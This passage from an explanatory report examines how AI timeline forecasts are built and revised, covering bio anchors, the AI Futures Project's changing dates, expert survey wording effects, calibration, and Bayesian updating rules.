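titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little conceptual or empirical support. Lifland answered that some decisions depend on timelines whether or not anyone models them. Someone who starts law school is betting that a legal career will still be worth having in several years' time, and refusing to put a number on that amounts to assuming that AI won't interfere. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a separate reply, praises titotal's technical work but finds the philosophical conclusion overconfident. Both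 sides recommend plans that work under a wide range of timelines. Lifland's point is that a planner still needs rough probabilities to choose the range, since spreading the chance evenly over the next thousand years would justify ignoring AI altogether.

### How one wrong parameter moved a forecast by decades

A model can also have a sound structure and still give a badly wrong date. The best example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She based the estimate on several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, then projected when companies would have that much effective compute. Her median date was about 2050.

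Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (February 2026) compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with what happened, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox. She was close on how fast companies would increase spending and how fast chips would get cheaper. But she assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

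The next table shows how much each error changes the wait, assuming effective compute has to grow about a trillionfold and does so at a constant rate. Cotra's model was more detailed, so these waits don't reproduce her dates.

| What is corrected | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Computing power only | 4.7-fold | 18 |
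| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting the figure for algorithmic progress alone removes nine of the ten years. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model, with a median of 2043. Crox put the corrected numbers into Davidson's model and got a median of 2030.

Critics at the time mostly attacked the biological comparisons, which turned out to matter much less than the growth rate. At 3.6-fold annual growth, a tenfold error in the amount of computation required changes the date by less than two years, whereas an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the whole wait. The blogger nostalgebraist came closer to the main problem by warning that a complicated-looking model might depend on one or two rough guesses, and he briefly mentioned algorithmic progress.

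Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from a study of image recognition. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or roughly 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, while progress towards transformative AI might require advances on several problems at once. Her reasons were sensible, but she should have raised it. In the simplified calculation, keeping the rate at 1.7 would have shortened the wait from 22 years to 18. Most of the remaining error came from her choice of evidence, because later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

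She acknowledged in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and that many readers would want to change her assumption. Yet her distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research identified a likely reason: the model treated core variables such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of ranges. The fixed 10% in the AI 2027 model was the same kind of mistake.

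Astral Codex Ten finds this history encouraging, since correcting one number would have produced a remarkably good forecast. One reader suggested instead that social pressure had largely determined the answer, though nobody can rerun the exercise to check. If so, a forecaster who had got algorithmic progress right in 2020 would have changed some other parameter until the date looked respectable again.

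Some forecasters decline to give a single answer because of this sensitivity. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* described a report in which different reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The commenter explained this in its introduction, then focused on possible pathways and how to respond to each.

### Adjusting a model's answer by judgement

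Forecasters who publish a date usually adjust a model's output to account for what they think the model leaves out. In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the output of the same new model in different ways.

Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved the whole distribution later, to a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027. He did this because the model assumed data would improve in step with algorithms, but a shortage of good data might slow progress, and because the model was likely to contain mistakes that nobody had found yet. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the AI 2027 model, choosing 2030 for SC when the model gave December 2028, and by late 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

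Kokotajlo kept the model's median but made both tails fatter. He gave about a 9% chance that AI progress would take off dramatically by the end of 2026, and about a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Part of him thought the median was too late, because AI had come so far in the previous five years that he found it hard to believe AC was more than five years away. He had learned to trust such intuitions, but suspected that the model was right this time. He also had private information that suggested earlier dates, but he wanted to err on the side of caution by giving later ones.

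The possibility that a model is wrong is enough reason to widen its distribution, but shifting the distribution earlier or later requires a reason to think that the errors lean in one direction. One argument for shifting it later is that a model leaves out obstacles its author hasn't thought of. But a model can also miss sources of progress, as Cotra's did with its low figure for algorithms. Lifland's evidence for a later date was one earlier model whose date had seemed too early, and that model had specific bugs that he had since fixed. By August 2026 his median for AC was January 2030, earlier than the December model's output before he adjusted it. This shows how weak a guide one past error can be, though not that the adjustment was unreasonable, since new evidence had arrived in the meantime.

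Adjustments of this kind can also count the same intuition twice. Many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses, so a forecaster who feels that progress will be slow may choose cautious parameters and then move the result later for the same reason. Publishing the model's output next to the final forecast, as Lifland did, at least shows readers how far the forecaster moved the result.

### How a question's wording changes the answer

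Asking many experts is one way to avoid relying on one person's judgement. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the largest survey of this kind, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each researcher gave three points on a probability distribution, such as the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The survey team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves.

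A group of 1,714 researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Another 774 researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be about the same as the first, or earlier, but it was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years.

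Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and thinking about real jobs may make full automation seem further away. Respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility. In addition, only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

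A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents estimated the probability that an event would happen by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would reach given probabilities. For the question about tasks, the 50% date was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second. The published date of 2047 weights the two methods equally, because nobody knows which is more accurate.

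By comparison, the combined forecast for tasks moved earlier by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Rewording the question therefore changed the answer more than the events of that year did. If people had firm views about when AI will reach a milestone, the wording would matter much less. AI Futures Project infers that most of the researchers hadn't thought much about the question, and Grace and colleagues point out that expertise in AI research isn't expertise in forecasting.

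This weakens the survey as evidence for any particular decade. It is better evidence of how uncertain researchers were in 2023, though even that depends on the question asked. The forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. The same researchers expected AI to be able to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19 years, a milestone closer to SAR than either of the headline questions.

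### Intervals that are too narrow

People can disagree widely and still each be too sure of their own answer. In late 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of these, they had to give a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. Before any of the answers were known, Carlini (2025) showed that the ranges were too narrow.

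For one question, readers gave 90% confidence ranges for the percentage of participants that the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. If these ranges were reliable, about 90% of them should contain the true answer. But they were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them. Anyone who was unsure could have answered 0 to 100%. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, ranges that contain the truth half the time need to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time.

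Carlini found that respondents were overconfident on every question, whether they expected AI to take most jobs or to fizzle out. They were readers of his who volunteered to answer, and few were professional forecasters, so the factor of 2.4 may not apply to people who build timeline models. The same test can also be applied to experts. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that AC would arrive by April 2030, and Lifland gave a little over 50%. They can't both be well calibrated on this question, though either could be right.

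### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people should respond to this disagreement by holding a wide distribution instead of siding with short or long timelines. His main reason is that when two equally informed people reach different conclusions, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time. For example, giving equal weight to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's August forecasts puts the chance of AC arriving by April 2030 at a little over 70%.

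Ord also points out that many forecasters already have broad distributions, which listeners miss when they hear only one date. His example is Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI, which had a mode of 2028, a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050. It gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when TED-AI would arrive, and he thinks that conclusion would be a better summary than "four years".

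Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks governments shouldn't use this uncertainty to pick whichever date suits them, just as a mayor shouldn't ignore a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. He also thinks they can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until the AI has arrived. He wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field. He gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

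In the discussion that followed, one reader accepted the broad distribution but rejected this advice. The reader gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. If automated research would make the book useless, those odds halve its value. The reader also thought that work aimed at early arrival did more good, because fewer people were doing it, the danger was greater, and it was easier to plan for a world like today's. They expected much of that work to stay useful if AI came late, and thought that work aimed at a late arrival tended to carry over less well to an early one. This objection is strong because it holds even for someone who shares Ord's probabilities. The weight to give each date depends on what a person can achieve if AI arrives then, as well as on how likely that date is.

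Another reader objected that Ord's milestones were vague and could be years apart. Ord replied that a more precise milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, would depend on how hard the last few jobs were to automate, which hardly matters for planning. That is a fair defence, but vague milestones make comparisons between experts less reliable, because some of the spread between their dates comes from differences in what they are forecasting. Pooling those dates widens the distribution without making it a better forecast of any one event.

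The case for equal weight also depends on experts being equally well informed. Someone with good evidence that one forecaster has better data or a better record should give that forecaster more weight. Without such evidence, Ord's rule is a sensible default. It is more useful for late arrival dates than for early ones, because a forecaster can often find evidence about whether AC will arrive next year, but there is little evidence to distinguish arrival in 2045 from arrival in 2070.

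### Slowdowns that people choose

Better models and better-informed experts couldn't remove the uncertainty about political choices. Governments or companies might decide to slow AI development, and their decision may depend on the forecasts.

Suppose, for example, that AI companies agreed on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits might rise over time, with each company having to show adequate safeguards before passing the next one. The companies would also need a way to tell when a model had reached a limit. They could easily measure how well a model predicts text, but that measure leaves out the abilities models gain later from reinforcement learning. If the limits were based on it, a company could stay under them while its models became much more capable.

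An agreement like this, which limits how far AI may exceed human ability, might delay AC and SAR very little, because those milestones require AI to match people at coding and research. It would mainly lengthen the time between SAR and superintelligence. A badly chosen measure of ability could change that, by stopping models that aren't yet dangerous or allowing ones that are. The length of any delay would also depend on how quickly companies could develop convincing safeguards, and AI that does research might speed that up too. Proposed limits on the computing power that companies use for capabilities research would cause delays earlier, because they slow the work that leads to SAR.

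Slowdowns are also more likely if AI advances quickly, because fast progress alarms people. Suppose there is a 60% chance that SAR is technically feasible by the end of 2027. If it is, there is a 40% chance that a slowdown delays it past that date, and if it isn't, there is only a 10% chance of a slowdown. The chance that SAR arrives by the end of 2027 is then 60% × 60%, or 36%. A forecaster who applied the average slowdown risk of 28% to every case would get 60% × 72%, or 43%. Using the average risk therefore corrects too little for early dates.

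This also makes a missed date hard to interpret. If companies sign a binding agreement of this kind and superintelligence does not appear by 2029, forecasters who expected it by then may still have been right about the technology. Judging them fairly would require a model to estimate how fast development would have gone without the agreement.

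## How a forecast should change when a milestone is late or early

The passing of time without a milestone arriving is enough to make a forecaster's median date later, even if nobody has slowed AI development. Readers often take a later date as a sign of bad forecasting. One reader told the AI Futures Project that they had lost some trust in its abilities because its shift from 2027 to 2031 was so drastic. Whether a later date should reduce trust depends on why it moved.

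### The effect of waiting

A forecast made in April 2025 gives some probability to dates that have since gone by. If the milestone didn't arrive on them, the forecaster has to share that probability among the remaining dates, in proportion to what each already had:

chance of arrival by date t, given no arrival so far = (F(t) − F(now)) ÷ (1 − F(now))

Here F(t) is the original chance of arrival by date t. How far the median moves depends on the shape of the forecast. The table compares three forecasts made in April 2025, all with a median of October 2028. It assumes the forecasters later learn only that the milestone hasn't arrived.

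| Shape of the forecast | Median in November 2026 | Median in October 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| The same chance every year (18%) | May 2030 | April 2032 |
| Uniform from April 2025 to April 2032 | July 2029 | July 2030 |
| Lognormal, with a sigma of 0.8 | May 2029 | April 2031 |

If the chance is the same every year, the median is always three and a half years away. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) calls this pattern memoryless, and biologists use it for species whose risk of extinction doesn't depend on their age. With a uniform forecast, the median is halfway between now and the last possible date, so it moves later by half the time that has passed. With the lognormal forecast, the invented example from the start of the report, nineteen months without the milestone rule out 16% of the probability and move the median seven months, from late 2028 to spring 2029. A forecaster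 who kept the median at October 2028 would need some evidence that progress had been faster than expected.

The three shapes differ in their hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now if it hasn't happened yet. This rate equals f(t) ÷ S(t), where f is the probability density and S is the chance that the event is still to come. It is constant for the memoryless forecast and rises ever faster towards the end of a uniform one. For a lognormal, it rises to a peak and then falls, as *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) points out in a study of how long stored facts stay current. In the example, the lognormal's rate is 0.23 a year in November 2026, peaks at 0.28 in late 2028 and falls to 0.22 by 2035.

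The median wait in the lognormal example is 2.5 years in November 2026, still 2.5 years in October 2028, and 2.7 years in April 2030. Someone with this forecast could therefore say the milestone is "about two and a half years" away for more than three years without changing their mind.

A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* was suspicious that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said something much like AGI was two to three years away and still seemed to be saying so 20 months later. The passage of time without AGI can justify this if the original forecast was broad, but not if "two to three years" was the whole range. If the forecast spread its probability evenly between two and three years, none of that probability fell in the first 20 months, so the median date should stay the same and is now only ten months away. Moving it 20 months later requires evidence that progress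 is slower than the forecaster thought.

When a milestone is late, the expected remaining wait can grow. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that this happens when the hazard rate is constant but unknown. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of a milestone is either 50% or 10%, and finds both equally likely. Her median wait is 2.2 years. If three years pass without the milestone, she should be 85% confident that the yearly chance is 10%, and her median remaining wait rises to 5.2 years.

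How much a forecaster learns from waiting depends on how soon they expected the event. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, treated each year since 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI, with an unknown chance of success. Starting from a 1-in-300 chance for the first year, he got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if nobody had built it by the end of 2020. The same starting point gives a 5% chance for the first 16 years after 1956, so more than six decades of failure barely change the forecast of someone who expected the work to take centuries. Someone who started from a 50% chance in the first year would have to cut their 16-year probability from 94% to 20%.

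As time passes without the milestone, the probability that it never arrives also rises. If the lognormal forecaster had initially set that probability at 10%, it would rise to 12% by November 2026 and 54% by April 2035.

### What should not drift

The probability of arrival by a fixed deadline follows a stricter rule than the median does. The average of its possible later values, weighted by how likely each is, must equal its current value. In the lognormal example, the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 was 38% in April 2025. There was a 16% chance that the milestone would arrive by November 2026, which would raise that probability to 100%, and an 84% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower it to 26%. The weighted average is 16% × 100% + 84% × 26%, or 38%.

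By the law of total probability, today's probability that AI research will be automated by a fixed deadline equals the expected value of tomorrow's probability. If a forecaster expects to revise hers upwards on average, she should already have done so. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the rule with the witch trials observed by the confessor Friedrich Spee. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. A forecaster makes the same mistake if she treats a strong new model as a sign that automation is close and a weak one as a sign that companies are hiding something better.

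This rule requires the average revision to be zero, but one direction can still be much more likely than the other. In the example, the forecaster can be 84% sure that her probability for the end of 2027 will have fallen by November 2026, and she still shouldn't lower it in advance, because the unlikely jump to 100% balances the likely fall to 26%. Since bad news about a deadline tends to arrive gradually and good news suddenly, a probability that falls a little every month doesn't show that the forecaster is slow to react.

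The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who discussed predictable revisions in a 2023 essay, derived from the same rule that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability for something will grow x-fold. Someone who gives SAR a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 should therefore think there is at most a 50% chance that they will ever raise that forecast to 10%, and at most a 10% chance that they will ever raise it to 50%.

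Carlsmith found that one of his own forecasts broke the rule. In an earlier report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. These numbers implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such AI existed. On reflection, he expected to be far more frightened at that point than an 8% risk would warrant, so he concluded that the 5% was too low.

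Forecasters of research automation can check their forecasts in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. She is 80% sure that AI will handle month-long projects within a year, and she would raise her forecast to 60% if it does. Even if she would lower it to zero otherwise, her probability today should be at least 80% × 60%, or 48%. She has to either raise her forecast now or plan a smaller increase for when AI handles month-long projects.

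The rule doesn't apply to the median dates that forecasters publish while they wait, because those dates come only from the cases where the milestone hasn't arrived. The effect is easiest to see with the mean. In April 2025 the lognormal forecast had a mean wait of 4.8 years. The wait averages 1.1 years in the 16% of cases where the milestone arrives by November 2026, and 5.5 years in the rest. The average over all cases is still 4.8 years, but if the milestone hasn't arrived by November 2026, a new forecast covers only the second group and gives a later date. The median's expected value can also change even when every case is counted, because the median isn't an average.

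Waiting doesn't necessarily make the forecast more precise either. In the example, the 80% interval is still 8.5 years wide after 19 months, and both ends have moved about nine months later. When a reader asked whether a year of data should narrow the forecast for AC, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that the range could easily widen if AC began to look further off.

### Evidence from intermediate milestones

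Forecasters usually have better evidence than the absence of the final milestone. They can compare benchmark scores, revenue and time horizons with what each hypothesis predicted for that date. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if progress is fast ÷ chance of the evidence if progress is slow)

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress is equally likely to match the AI 2027 scenario (a pace of 1) or to go half as fast (a pace of 0.5). Her measurement of the pace has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. She measures 0.65, the overall figure for quantitative predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

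A pace of 0.65 is 1.75 standard deviations below 1 and 0.75 above 0.5. The relative chances of seeing this pace are e^(−1.75²/2), or 0.216, if progress is fast and e^(−0.75²/2), or 0.755, if it is slow. The probability that progress is fast therefore falls from 50% to 0.216 ÷ (0.216 + 0.755), or 22%. If fast progress would bring SC in March 2027 and slow progress in early 2029, the chance of SC by the end of 2027 also falls from 50% to 22%, while the chance by the end of 2029 hardly changes.

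The result is very sensitive to the measured pace. Every 0.1 added to that pace multiplies the odds of fast progress by 3.5, and the AI Futures Project found that the measured pace depended on how it combined and compared the data.

| How the group measured the pace | Measured pace | Chance that progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions, grouped by category | about 0.65 | 22% |
| Mean of the individual predictions | 0.75 | 50% |
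| Median of the individual predictions | 0.84 | 75% |
| Time horizon, against the curve originally published | 0.66 | 25% |
| Time horizon, against a corrected curve | 1.04 | 97% |

The group preferred averaging by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considered less informative than direct measures of capability. That is reasonable, but the spread in the table suggests that an error of 0.2 is too small. With an error of 0.4, a measured pace of 0.65 still leaves a 42% chance that progress is fast, so the forecaster learns little from it.

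Two hypotheses also describe her beliefs crudely, since neither predicts 0.65. If she starts with a bell curve centred on 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and keeps the original error of 0.2, the same measurement moves her best estimate of the pace to 0.69. This smaller revision is probably closer to how a forecaster should react to one year's results.

A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same delay twice. If she divides her probability between fast and slow progress, she already moves some of it towards slow progress when she accounts for the milestone not having arrived. She should then move more in response to the measured pace only to the extent that it adds information beyond the milestone's absence.

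People tend to revise their beliefs too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found this pattern in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. AI forecasters often see weak evidence, because companies release new models every few weeks. If the pattern holds for them, they probably overreact to single releases and underreact to stronger evidence, such as METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic had doubled.

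### Four reasons for a new date

A forecaster may move her date later because time has passed, because the trend is slower than she thought, because the threshold was wrong, or because she has corrected her model. Each reason calls for a different change. The last column below uses the earlier time-horizon example, in which a doubling time of four months puts AC in mid-2029.

| Reason | What the forecaster should change | Example |
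|---|---|---|
| Time has passed | Remove the dates that have gone by and rescale the rest | Same doubling time and threshold |
| The trend is slower | The growth rate, which delays every later milestone and the most distant ones most | Five months per doubling delays AC by nine months |
| The threshold was wrong | The date of that milestone, but not the trend | A threshold four times as high delays AC by eight months |
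| The model had a mistake | Everything the mistake affected, including past forecasts | Depends on the mistake |

A slower trend and a wrong threshold can delay AC by nearly the same amount, so the forecaster has to look at time horizons to tell them apart. If horizons are growing more slowly than she predicted, she overestimated the trend. If they reach one work-year on schedule but companies still can't do without their software engineers, she set the threshold too low and should move her AC forecast later without changing her forecasts of the horizon.

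When AI does part of the research, an early delay may understate the final one. Suppose a milestone would take 36 months at today's speed, but AI's help raises the speed steadily as the work advances, to five times today's by the end. The milestone then takes 14.5 months. If AI helps half as much at every stage, so that the final speed is only three times today's, it takes 19.8 months. A quarter of the way through the work, the second case is one month behind the first. By the end it is more than five months behind, because the gap in speed between the two cases keeps growing. A forecaster who saw the one-month delay and stretched the whole schedule by the same 17% would expect the milestone after about 17 months, nearly three months too early.

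Not every delay grows like this. If a company loses two months to a failed training run and AI is as helpful as expected at each level of ability, every later milestone moves by about two months. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether AI is giving researchers less help than she assumed. She can't learn this from a late benchmark score alone.

Slower growth in training compute and research staff also lengthens delays. The AI Futures Project calculated that at 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the group also allowed for this slower growth, the takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Dividing the remaining time by the measured pace therefore gives a date that is somewhat too early.

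Correcting a model is different from the other three because the forecaster learns nothing new about AI. The law of total probability assumes a forecaster who has already worked out everything her beliefs imply, and one with a bug in her code hasn't. She should make the whole correction at once, however large it is, and recalculate her old predictions before she compares them with events. The two time-horizon figures in the earlier table show what can go wrong if she doesn't recalculate. Progress looked a third slower than predicted when compared with the group's first published curve, which contained an error, but it was slightly ahead of the corrected curve. Anyone who didn't know about the error would have wrongly recorded a slowdown.

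Published revisions often mix these reasons. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because METR's trial had found that AI slowed developers down. Some apparent revisions result only from comparing different statistics, as when newspapers confused the AI Futures Project's modes and medians and reported a delay. In the lognormal example, comparing the original mode with the median 19 months later would suggest a delay of more than two years, although the median had moved by seven months.

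### Testing a series of revisions

An outsider can rarely check whether a forecaster gave each piece of evidence the right weight. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only the series of probabilities she gave for one event. It compares two quantities:

- movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in her probability p
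- uncertainty reduction, which is how much p(1 − p) falls between the first forecast and the last

On average, the amount a rational forecaster changes her mind equals the amount her uncertainty falls. If she keeps changing her mind by large amounts, she should usually end up more certain, because she should be learning something.

The proof takes one line of algebra. When the probability goes from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q). Since the expected value of q is p, the expected value of this expression is zero, and so is the expected sum over any number of steps.

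Suppose a forecaster's probability that AC will arrive by the end of 2028 goes from 0.5 to 0.3, back to 0.5 and then to 0.8. The movement is 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09, or 0.17. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.09. Her movement is almost twice what that reduction warrants, and all the excess comes from the step from 0.3 to 0.5. The test can never flag a step that starts from 0.5, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

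In 2025, AGI timelines shortened sharply after the first reasoning models came out, then lengthened in the second half of the year, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026). A rational forecaster would also reverse course if the evidence pointed one way and then the other, so the reversal may not have been an overreaction, even though it looks like one.

One series of forecasts proves little because movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone forecasting whether two coin tosses will both land heads. If the first toss is heads and the second is tails, the probability goes from 25% to 50% to 0. The movement is 5/16 and the uncertainty reduction is only 3/16, although the person has made no mistake. For a question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, the simplest version of their test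 rejects rationality at the 95% level only if the movement exceeds 5. They believe the true cutoff is about 1.3, which is still far above the movement of 0.17 in the series above. They recommend a total movement of at least 3 before using the standard statistical test, which would take about 18 such series.

Too little movement is even harder to detect. A forecaster who lowers her probability slightly every month until the deadline passes has almost no movement, but one such series can't show that she was irrational. The absence of large jumps would become suspicious only across many questions.

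Across many questions, people revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 forecasters' probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who revised a lot on one event tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and reduction in uncertainty were almost equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid price changes that looked like noise.

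Noise matters for AI forecasts too, because people rarely know their own probabilities to the nearest percentage point. It adds twice its variance to the movement at every step. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to AI agents, corrects for this. If a forecaster's monthly figure varies at random by about 3 percentage points, the noise adds 0.0018 a month, or 0.11 over five years. For a question that starts at 50%, that is more than two fifths of the movement a rational forecaster should expect.

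The test requires the variance of each forecast as well as its mean date, but most AI forecasters publish only dates. Any series of mean dates, however erratic, could come from a rational person who was uncertain enough. The expected squared movement of the mean date equals the expected fall in variance. The lognormal example starts with a variance of about 21 square years, so someone who holds that forecast should expect squared movements that add up to about 21 by the time the milestone arrives. That is equivalent to 21 revisions of one year or about five of two years. Forecasters would have to publish probabilities for the same few deadlines at regular intervals to let others check whether their revisions are too large.

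## How one group's dates moved in 2025 and 2026, and why

The AI Futures Project has kept unusually full records of its forecast revisions. Its members moved their dates two to four years later during 2025, then earlier in three steps during 2026. The table shows their all-things-considered forecasts, drawn from the group's January 2026 retrospective and later updates. It uses "TED-AI" for what the group often called AGI.

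| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Statistic | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Mode | 2027 | Slowdowns left unclear |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | Median | 2028 | Slowdowns left unclear |
| April 2025 | Lifland | SC | Median | 2030 | Slowdowns left unclear |
| April 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | Median | 2031 | Slowdowns left unclear |
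| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | Median | 2030 | Slowdowns left unclear |
| November 2025 | Lifland | TED-AI | Median | 2035 | Slowdowns left unclear |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Median | Late 2029 | Slowdowns left unclear |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Median | Early 2032 | Slowdowns left unclear |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | TED-AI | Median | December 2030 | Slowdowns left unclear |
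| January 2026 | Lifland | TED-AI | Median | January 2035 | Slowdowns left unclear |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Median | Mid-2028 | Slowdowns left unclear |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Median | Mid-2030 | Slowdowns left unclear |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Median | November 2027 | As fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | Median | January 2029 | As fast as technically feasible |
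| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | Median | January 2030 | As fast as technically feasible |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | Median | End of 2028 | As fast as technically feasible |
| November 2026 | All authors | SAR | Most likely outcome | Some time in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | All authors | TED-AI | Probability before 2028 | 35% to 65% | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

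The December post gives Lifland's AC median as mid-2032, while the April update reports that same forecast as early 2032.

### The years before the new model

The forecasts moved later in 2025 after years of moving earlier. Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 implied a median of about 2070 for AGI, and by December 2022, around the time he joined OpenAI, his median was 2027. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, partly because he suspected that people who work on AI safety lean towards short timelines. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, after he and other forecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. By April 2025 it was 2031.

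In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028. He credited an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic about the gap that would remain between an AI that had mastered the benchmarks and a superhuman coder. But he suspected he found it convincing only because the slowdown in pretraining had already changed his intuitions. In August he moved his forecast to the end of 2029, around the time of a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, and in November he said "around 2030" because events were running somewhat slower than in AI 2027. Lifland moved his forecast to 2035 that month because of early results from the group's new model.

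### Five years from a new model

The new model came out on 30 December 2025. To compare it with the old one, AI Futures Project ran both with Lifland's parameters at their median values. The old model, with superexponential horizon growth, gave January 2027 for SC, and the new one gave December 2031. The gap is three and a quarter years if the old model uses exponential growth instead, but the group considered the superexponential version a closer match to the new model.

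| What changed | Delay to SC |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before SC | about 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for horizon growth | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | about 1 year |

The two years for early automation come from two flaws in the old model. It made no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, so if AI made research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast forever. It also overestimated how much AI would help in the years before SC. About half of that excess came from the bug that titotal's critique exposed, and the rest came from an optimistic way of filling in the intermediate values.

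Very little of the five-year change came from observing AI progress. The group attributes 0.6 of a year to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than its old parameters had predicted. This may be an overestimate, because the comparison ignores Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% reliability. If we also count the whole change in projected computing power and staff as new evidence, the total is 1.6 years, or about a third of the change. The group said that improvements to its forecasting model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

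So the new date was mainly a reason to trust the old model less. A forecaster who had never relied on that model had little reason to change her own date by close to five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland hadn't fully relied on it, and between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved by only about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half.

### What the newspapers compared

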